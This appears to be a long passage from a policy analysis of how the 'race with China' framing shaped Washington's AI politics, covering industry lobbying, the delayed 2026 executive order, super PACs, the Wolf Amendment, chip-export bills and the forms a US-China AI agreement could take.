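Hostile views of the Soviet Union seem to have hardened fastest when nobody was negotiating over the weapons in dispute. The missile gap spread in the late 1950s, when diplomats were discussing tests but not missiles and Washington had no way of counting Soviet launchers. The Senate set terms for SALT II by adopting Jackson's amendment in September 1972, after Nixon had signed SALT I and two months before the new talks opened. Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger both date from the autumn of 1976, when Ford had put the negotiations aside.

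A likely reason is that during a negotiation the president has a text, experts who know it and allies with a stake in its success. During a lull, critics face less resistance and can compare the present with an ideal deal instead of a real one. By the time Carter had a treaty to defend, his opponents had been campaigning for two and a half years.

However, lulls and hostility may share a cause, since worsening relations can produce both. Ford stopped negotiating at least partly because he faced strong critics, rather than the reverse. Reagan is also a counterexample, since he softened his language during the longest break in arms control talks of his presidency, from 1983 to 1985. A leader who wanted a different relationship could use a lull to prepare his voters for one.

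The time between signing and a Senate vote is a weak guide to a treaty's fate. The Senate voted on the test ban after 50 days, the INF Treaty after 171 and New START after 258. SALT II had waited 199 days when Carter asked for a delay, so it was not unusually slow. Unlike the others, it lacked the votes when it was signed, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan before Carter had found them.

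## Who made "the race with China" a central argument in Washington, and to what end?

Companies have taken a more public part in the talk of an AI race with China than the missile maker Convair took in the missile gap controversy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and his co-authors Liu, Snell and Hashim trace the companies' role in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). Liu described much of it for general readers in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, a news publication that Hashim edits.

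Their evidence includes newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress, which they connect with the policies companies wanted, from military contracts to lighter regulation. This method can show who used the argument, when, and for which request, but not how much the argument changed a decision, because the companies also brought officials money, staff and technical advice. A collection of examples also leaves out requests that companies made without mentioning China.

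It is hard to say whether companies passed the race frame to officials or picked it up from them, because the closest studies do not count race language over the years. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed a 300,000-word sample of how politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public talked about AI in the EU, Britain and the United States. Four frames dominated, among them war and a mixture of journey and race. Stone concluded that industry speakers chose their frames deliberately and that campaigners for safer AI did not, but the study did not track the frames from year to year. A study summarized by BISA, the British International Studies Association, compared 81 American, Chinese and EU documents from 2016 to mid-2023. It reconstructed the story each government told about AI competition but did not measure how common that story was.

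### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published its AI plan. That year Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer.

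Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used competition with China as an argument against regulation in 2018. The Senate had called him to testify about Facebook's treatment of its users, an issue unrelated to China, after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of them. He described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if the United States restricted innovation in fields such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had jogged through Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

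Defence companies wanted contracts. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The budget would probably have grown even without their lobbying, since military leaders wanted the technology too. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, was already urging technology companies to work with the Pentagon.

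The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, brought together government and industry under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In 2021 it warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial developers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. According to WIRED, Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, helped bring about the chip controls of October 2022.

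Matheny had earlier researched threats to human survival at Oxford, which complicates the picture of an industry selling a threat. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how worry in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into worry about China in particular, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first. Some of the people most concerned about AI's dangers therefore helped make the race frame official policy. They could have applied the shared-risk frame to the same dangers, but many came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and that the first country to build it would keep a lasting advantage.

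In January 2025, reporters from the news site Axios wrote that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials had come back to China. Officials are not named in background conversations, so what they say there is a little closer to private opinion than what they say in speeches. The conversations suggest that the officials believed the story, as Snyder's theory of coalitions would predict, although they still choose their words when talking to reporters.

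### Opposite demands, one argument

The argument moved into state politics in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047. The bill was the first American proposal to make AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so the warning about China may have made little difference.

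Some companies began to describe the competition as a war instead of a race. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A printed code linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

The White House then invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every proposal to it. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government, and looser copyright limits on training data. The link with China is clear for data centres, but for copyright it depends on assuming that American developers would fall behind if they had to pay for books and articles that Chinese developers used freely.

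Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia both said that the United States had to win, but they asked for opposite policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for tighter controls on chip exports and warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he described a strategy in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly and deny key chips to their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then become democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a militarily superior alliance.

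Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump to lift a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions. Huang argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American-designed chips, according to Phenomenal World (2025).

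Anthropic and Nvidia mean different things by winning. For Anthropic, the winner is whoever first builds AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage, so each advanced chip sold to China makes an American loss more likely. For Nvidia, the winner is the country whose chips and software the rest of the world uses. David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI until March 2026, shared Nvidia's view. Each definition also suits the company that holds it, since export controls hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors and looser rules let Nvidia sell more.

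The difference matters for cooperation. A country racing toward a decisive weapon would consider almost any verified limit dangerous unless it were sure its rival had stopped too, but one competing for customers could share test methods with China, lose very little, and perhaps even reassure buyers. Politicians who talk about "the race with China" could mean either, so the phrase alone is a poor guide to how much they would concede.

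Internet Governance Project (2026) objects that Anthropic's positions conflict. Limiting the release of dangerous models everywhere would require China's help, yet Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips and accuses Chinese developers of stealing through distillation (training one model on another's answers). The two positions are in tension, but during the Cold War the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union while signing arms control treaties with it. Chip controls could also give Washington something to trade, though it kept them out of its September 2026 proposal to Beijing.

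### A general case against rules

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that officials who equate leadership in AI with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". By this reasoning, safety rules endanger the nation because they slow companies down, and slower companies would lose to China. If China's leaders reason in the same way, each country's deregulation gives the other a reason to deregulate.

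Abiri documents how widely companies adopted the language of a race with China in their advice on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote of a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome", and Anthropic cited China's efforts to build powerful AI with military uses.

He thinks the reasoning fails because leads in AI do not last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards gives up lasting protection for a temporary advantage. He adds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that weak rules make it easier for hostile groups to misuse AI.

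People who fear a decisive breakthrough could answer that a lead of a few months might be enough if AI speeds up its own development. "Nearly irresistible" also seems too strong. California's legislators resisted the argument when they passed SB 1047, and so did the 99 senators who voted in 2025 to protect states' power to regulate AI.

Some speakers have also cited China as a country that regulates too much. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) groups the recurring ideas in Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia AI, warned senators at one hearing against adopting the kind of regulations China had put in place. Zuckerberg had warned in 2018 that Chinese companies would pull ahead if American rules were stricter than China's. A company can thus cite China against regulation whether Chinese rules are lax or strict, which suggests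 that the argument does not depend much on what China does.

### Attacks on cooperation itself

Most of these campaigns opposed domestic rules. In the spring of 2026, however, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

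This criticism raises F, the penalty for dealing with the rival at all, because it concerned the people Sanders associated with, not the terms of any agreement. Sanders is an unusual test because he is used to conservative criticism, and this episode may have hurt him very little. A senator in a close election might have declined the invitation, but outsiders would never learn of it.

At about the same time, Bessent posted that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. He was also preparing to lead possible talks with China, and in September he proposed the incident alert system. His talk of a race evidently did not stop him from negotiating.

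Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America (not David Sacks), was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance in AI". She said a Chinese participant told the conference that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the best direct evidence so far that people in a rival country hear domestic talk, although it rests on one remark that Transformer reports second-hand. Opposition from their own companies and ministries may also have hindered Chinese safety advocates more than any American document did.

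### The order Trump postponed

In May 2026 the race argument helped delay a presidential decision on AI safety. Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking, and administration officials then spent weeks drafting an executive order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft that mostly told agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences. It also invited companies to show the government their most advanced models before release, and it expressly ruled out any compulsory licence. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the government could have had up to 90 days to test a model. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the plan.

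Trump was to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it began, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump gave the American lead over China as his reason. David Sacks had telephoned him that morning, and Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who also develops advanced AI, made similar calls. Sacks had reportedly said earlier in the week that he would not oppose the voluntary tests, but he now told Trump that they could become a licensing system and that a later administration might make them compulsory.

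Trump may have had reasons besides competition with China for postponing the AI executive order. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. One source told reporters that Trump "hates regulation", and government agencies were still fighting over which of them should run the tests. Even if these were his reasons, he might still have named China in public, because a threat to the American lead is easier to defend than a scheduling problem.

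Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, twelve days after the planned ceremony. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Fortune (2026) noted that it was not immediately clear how else the text differed from the one he had refused. The objectors therefore seem to have won a shorter review but did not prevent one. Domestic opponents of the 1963 test ban similarly weakened that agreement without stopping it.

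Trump also had allies who wanted more regulation. Days before the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters asked him to require tests of powerful models. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's dangers, 79% favoured government tests before release. The administration later drafted another order, to create a self-regulatory organization for companies that build the most advanced models, but it also stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

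An order about American companies can still affect agreements with China. Governments can exchange methods for testing dangerous models only if they have such methods and people who know how to use them. Delays in building that capacity at home leave American negotiators with less to offer.

### What the super PACs bought

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own. Public First, a rival network that Anthropic has helped fund, supported candidates who wanted more regulation.

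Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to election filings examined in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Of this, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one New York City Democrat, Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI. He lost in June. Afterward the groups became more cautious, and by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

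Most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed in November lost, including the candidate in South Carolina who was their biggest bet of the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted $250 million in spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together. Their candidates won every safe race, which makes the groups' overall record look good, but in competitive races most of the money went to candidates who lost.

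These defeats are weak evidence about the race frame. Chow (2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) attributes part of the Democrats' success in winning Congress to anger about data centres, a mostly local issue. A voter who dislikes a nearby data centre may still want to beat China. The results do suggest that a candidate who supports AI rules can survive heavy industry spending in a general election. Bores's defeat may worry candidates in primaries, where fewer people vote, though he could have lost for other reasons.

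### Companies change their message

By September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown on safety grounds. Trump replied that the United States had to keep its lead over China, and his allies dismissed the warnings as exaggerated or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the speech with what Amodei and Altman were about to ask for.

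They addressed the Security Council the next day. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei proposed common standards and verification, and Altman also asked governments to share incident reports quickly. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg observed that this undercut the industry's usual argument that companies cannot escape the race.

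Neither government accepted the request. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to create a new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Many Chinese companies release such models. Bessent had proposed the incident alert system three days earlier, so the two executives' speeches cannot have prompted it.

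Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, the company behind the "AI War" advertisement. Companies can place people who share their views in government, but they cannot make those officials change their minds when the companies do. Altman dropped the race argument in a single speech, while the officials who had adopted it kept using it against him. This fits Pierson's account of lock-in better than it fits the theory of audience costs, since nobody seems to have punished Altman for the reversal.

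The industry remained divided. Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei and Altman in an interview with NBC News that week. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greater danger was control of AI by a few companies and countries. Large, rich companies could also most easily afford extensive testing and verification, so Amodei and Altman's request was not clearly against their own interests.

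In early October, about a week after the Washington summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Sincere warnings, interested critics

Companies can reasonably say that they did not invent the competition. China's government has published its ambition to lead in AI, and the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes an April congressional hearing at which the chairman called the smuggling of AI chips to China "a pervasive threat". But Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, argues that American actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story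 of a race to superintelligence. Both claims could be true, because two countries can compete hard for markets and military advantage without both trying to reach superintelligence first.

A person can also oppose safety rules in good faith. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May order but accepted that companies that took part would release their models later than those that didn't. Someone could think that early government access added too little security to justify the delay. It was also unclear whether the government's testers could keep up, since companies had recently released six advanced models in three months.

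One test of speakers' sincerity is whether they keep making an argument when it hurts their interests. Zuckerberg's view of China changed once he had little prospect of doing business there, which makes his 2018 warning look convenient. After his 2024 essay about the free world, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. These investments show that he believed his own forecast of an AI boom, but they also gave him a financial reason to keep others believing it. Amodei and Altman risked angering the president when they asked for shared rules, so their warnings about losing control deserve more weight than their earlier warnings about losing to China, which mostly supported policies their companies wanted.

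The critics have financial backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. It wants governments to take AI's dangers seriously, so it has reason to welcome criticism of companies that oppose safety rules. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. But Liu's article is unflattering to the foundation, because it lists it among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's approach to China, through grants to think tanks and support for fellows in government offices. Readers can also check the advertisements, testimony and company submissions, which are public.

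## What has Congress done to the room for an AI agreement with China?

Much of Washington's race talk comes from members of Congress, who can also write it into law. A hostile hearing makes an agreement with China politically damaging for a president. A law can forbid part of the agreement, withhold the money for it, or rule out a concession the president meant to offer. So far Congress has legislated mostly on space, investment and chips, and very little on AI safety.

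### Hearings and recommendations

In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Sam Altman and other executives at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". On 11 June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, held one titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". Quaggin (2026) reports in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that members of both parties wanted the United States to keep its lead. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said the leading nation in AI would "command the high ground in military power". Banks sponsors a bill to block sales of advanced chips to China. Worry about losing the lead could have produced both the speech and the bill, so the bill's progress is weak evidence that such speeches persuade anyone.

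In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called on Congress to create a "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority for AI supplies in defence procurement. The commission can only advise, and Congress did not create the programme.

Conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for sharing a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026, but no law barred him from doing so. By contrast, NASA, the American space agency, would probably have broken the law if it had spent money on hosting official Chinese visitors in one of its buildings.

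### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added a restriction to a spending law. It bars NASA from using federal money to plan or carry out any project with China that involves no other country. The restriction covers Chinese government agencies and any Chinese-owned company, according to The Aerospace Corporation (2025). Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* notes that it also binds the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which now has a leading role in AI policy.

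The law allows exceptions, according to Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment*. After consulting the FBI, the agency must certify that the activity poses "no risk" of passing China information with security or economic value. It must also certify that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. It would be hard for an exchange of methods for testing dangerous AI models to meet the "no risk" standard, because its purpose is to share information that matters to security. However, Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* tells researchers that the limits do not affect communication with Chinese government bodies if another country also takes part.

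The restriction lasts only as long as the spending law that contains it, so Congress has to keep renewing it. Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* cites the version of January 2026, which followed congressional inquiries into possible violations. By then Wolf had been out of Congress for eleven years, and the White House had changed parties three times. Legislators risk nothing by copying last year's sentence, while a member who tried to delete it would have to explain why NASA should work with China. Pierson's account of lock-in predicts this pattern. The pressure now is for stricter enforcement, which the Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) demanded in June.

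Specialists disagree about how much cooperation the law has stopped. According to Payload, it has stalled cooperation in practice, despite the exceptions. The Space Review reported that Mike Gold, who chaired a federal advisory committee on commercial space transportation, denied that it is a prohibition at all. NASA has worked with China under its terms, though mainly on aviation and Earth science. Scott Pace, who directs the Space Policy Institute at George Washington University, doubts that repeal would change much, because NASA has no backlog of projects it wants to pursue with Chinese companies (American Security Project). According to a commentary from the think tank CSIS, the restriction backfired by encouraging China to speed up its own space programme. But China already had large ambitions in space and might have moved just as fast without it.

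Delay and excessive caution are easier to document. In August 2023 China offered foreign scientists access to rocks that its Chang'e-5 probe had brought back from the Moon. NASA's lawyers then had to check whether China's conditions broke American law, and the agency's head, Bill Nelson, said he saw no violation so far, according to Verdict. In 2013 NASA refused to let Chinese scientists attend a conference on distant planets at its Ames centre in California. Some astronomers announced a boycott, Wolf wrote that his law did not require the exclusion, and NASA relented. Officials had applied the law more broadly than Wolf intended, probably because they risked little by refusing a Chinese visitor.

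The White House science office tested the law in its first year, when its director, John Holdren, took part in talks with Chinese officials in May 2011. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded that Congress could not use a spending condition to stop the president's chosen representatives from conducting diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. Congress has kept the restriction since then, and presidents have continued to hold talks with China.

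The Wolf Amendment does not cover the Treasury, which leads the AI talks, or the Commerce Department, which has an office for testing AI models. But the same annual spending bill funds both the Commerce Department and NASA, so a legislator who wanted to block an exchange of test methods would only need to add the testing office's name to the amendment. A similar 1999 law already applies to the Pentagon and could limit talks on military AI. It bars exchanges with the Chinese military that would create a national security risk by exposing subjects such as nuclear operations and surveillance.

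### Research, investment and chips

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised investors with a cheap and capable model. Days later, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, American investment in Chinese AI, and joint AI research with Chinese companies. The research ban would probably have covered safety work. The bill has not become law, and it was not among the four that lawmakers were pressing their colleagues to pass in November 2026.

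In December 2025, Congress passed a defence law that restricts American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI, advanced chips and some other technologies. The law gives the Treasury until about March 2027 to write the rules. President Biden had started a narrower programme by executive order in 2023, which any later president could have cancelled alone, but ending the restrictions now requires another act of Congress.

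The chip bills were close to passing in early December 2026. Legislators had attached them to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded legislators to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's bill. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a chip-tracking bill. In July Senator Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

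A scandal then helped the bills advance. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last legislator whose approval the bills needed to join the defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Shortly after Scott signed off, Huang, back in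 his job, acknowledged at a televised hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The scandal made the bills harder to oppose, but the unanimous committee vote in March shows that both parties supported them well before it.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect on an AI safety agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment (2011) | Bars NASA and the White House science office from bilateral work with China | In the spending law of January 2026 | Rules out a role for two agencies unless they certify an exception |
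| Hawley's bill (2025) | Would ban AI trade, investment and joint research | Not law | Would probably have blocked safety research with Chinese companies |
| Investment limits (2025) | Restrict American money for Chinese AI and chip companies | Law, with Treasury rules due by about March 2027 | Make one concession harder to offer |
| AI Overwatch Act | Would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in overseas data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block other advanced-chip licences | Headed for the defence bill | Would remove the concession on chips |
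| Chip Security Act | Would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad | Headed for the defence bill | Might help with verification |
| MATCH Act | Would press allies to stop selling China advanced chipmaking equipment | Headed for the defence bill | Would remove a further concession |

The administration can now let China buy H200 chips, which are a generation older than Blackwell, and could in principle offer better ones. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law in December 2026, it will rule out Blackwell sales until at least mid-2028, about seven months before Trump's term ends. Chinese officials recognised the stakes early, and in July Beijing denounced the plan to add three export measures to the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

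The Chip Security Act could help or hinder an agreement. Knowing where advanced chips are would help a government verify a limit on AI development. But the act's tracking system would cover only chips that American companies had sold abroad, not those China makes itself, and Beijing would have little reason to trust an American system. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, points out that the House committee's text lets the Commerce Department rely on "periodic" audits. Unless inspections are random or at short notice, a smuggler can move the chips beforehand.

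### What a president can promise alone

American presidents have several ways to make a deal with another government, and most of them do not need a vote in Congress.

| Form of agreement | Consent it needs at home | What it could contain on AI | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment, with no legal force | The president's | Talks, stated principles, an incident channel | Stop honouring it |
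| Executive agreement, which binds under international law | The president's, using the president's own powers or existing laws | Detailed duties to report incidents or exchange test methods | Give the notice that the agreement requires |
| Agreement that Congress approves by law | A majority in both houses | Verified limits on military AI or on companies | Give notice, although the law at home stands until Congress repeals it |
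| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Verified limits | Give notice |

Trump could therefore announce the SI Dialogue and the incident channel in September 2026 without asking the Senate. Kennedy set up the Moscow hotline in a similar way in 1963, and the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement was also an executive agreement. A 1972 law still requires the executive branch to send Congress the texts of such agreements, and Congress extended it in 2022 to important non-binding deals.

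A verified limit on military AI would probably need a treaty or a new statute. A 1961 law requires one or the other before a president can commit the country to reduce or limit its armed forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner." Nixon took the Interim Agreement on missiles to both houses in 1972, which gave Senator Jackson the chance to attach his amendment. A verified limit on commercial AI might also need a treaty or statute, since no existing law clearly lets a president cap the size of a company's models to satisfy a foreign government. A president might try to use emergency powers instead, but companies would probably sue.

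Even a deal that needs no vote may need money for staff, secure equipment or inspectors. Congress can refuse to provide that money or forbid its use, as it did with NASA. Legislators who dislike the SI Dialogue can therefore weaken it without voting on the dialogue itself.

Senate approval gives an agreement only limited protection from a later president. Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a political commitment rather than a treaty, in 2018. But George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, thirty years after the Senate approved it, by giving six months' notice and without a Senate vote. A treaty mostly makes leaving harder politically. An incident channel that officials on both sides come to rely on might outlast a treaty that a president's party strongly opposes.

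### Democrats in September, Republicans in the autumn

As Xi's visit to Washington approached, Democrats pressed Trump to negotiate about AI. On 14 September, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were circulating a letter by Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asking Trump to lead an international effort to set global rules. On 18 September, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and 28 others wrote to Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. They asked for shared safety standards and red lines, a standing crisis channel, measures against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contacts between the two countries' researchers (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Two days later Bessent proposed his alert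 system. Officials must have prepared it earlier, so the letter is stronger evidence that Democrats supported talks than that they influenced the proposal.

In a letter on 23 September, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators urged Trump to seek a formal agreement with Xi on human control of autonomous systems and the testing of advanced models. They also wanted "technological verification" of its terms, according to Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. This would amount to verified limits, although the senators named no ceiling. The 17 who signed are about a quarter of the number a treaty could need, though other senators might also vote for one and some signatories might object to the details.

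On the same day, the Senate's Democratic leader, Charles Schumer, told reporters that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes the news conference, at which Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim demanded votes on the chip bills. Warren said she wanted Congress to set export policy by law, so that it would not depend on talks between the administration and China that included technology executives.

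A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, replied that Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". He disputed Schumer's facts but did not defend selling chips to China, even though the administration had licensed H200 sales in May. This is close to what Krebs and Jackson call rhetorical coercion, because the president had made winning the race the test of AI policy and his opponents used that test against him.

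Democrats evidently saw no conflict between talking to China about safety and refusing to sell it chips. The two positions can support each other, because a legislator who fears that China will catch up can more easily accept limits on American AI if China's supply of chips is already restricted. Critics could also call the combination opportunism by a party with an election six weeks away, and for some members it may have been.

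Republican statements that autumn dealt more with competition than with safety. On 20 November, hours after Trump returned from Shenzhen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the House committees on homeland security and on China, warned that Beijing was using AI to make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* contrasted their warning with Trump's warm tone toward Xi. To strengthen American industry, they asked Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use those developers' products. They did not press him to end the SI Dialogue.

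Republican legislators' restraint about the dialogue is weak evidence that they would accept other agreements with China, because the September deals were shallow and a Republican president made them. Goldfien's explanation of the hawk's advantage implies that the same legislators might attack an identical deal made by a Democratic president.

### The next Congress

Democrats won Congress in the November elections, and the new members take office in January 2027. By custom, the winning party's senior member on each committee becomes its chair, so Meeks would lead the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Cantwell the Senate Commerce Committee. Both helped write the September letters, and as chairs they could call hearings on the SI Dialogue and defend its budget. On 5 November, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued that the next Congress would need a continuing dialogue.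 *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying that China's Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do.

The same custom would put Warren in charge of the committee that oversees export controls, and she backs all three chip measures in the defence package. The elections may therefore make agreement on safety easier and concessions on chips harder. Democrats will also choose a presidential candidate within two years, and they have already found it useful to attack Trump as soft on China. They could support AI talks in principle and still condemn whatever deal he signs.

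An AI treaty with China remains far off. The Senate approved New START in 2010 because 13 Republicans joined the Democrats, after Obama had promised large sums for nuclear weapons. No Republican leader has yet said what they would want in return for voting for limits on AI.

### A smaller win-set or fewer concessions?

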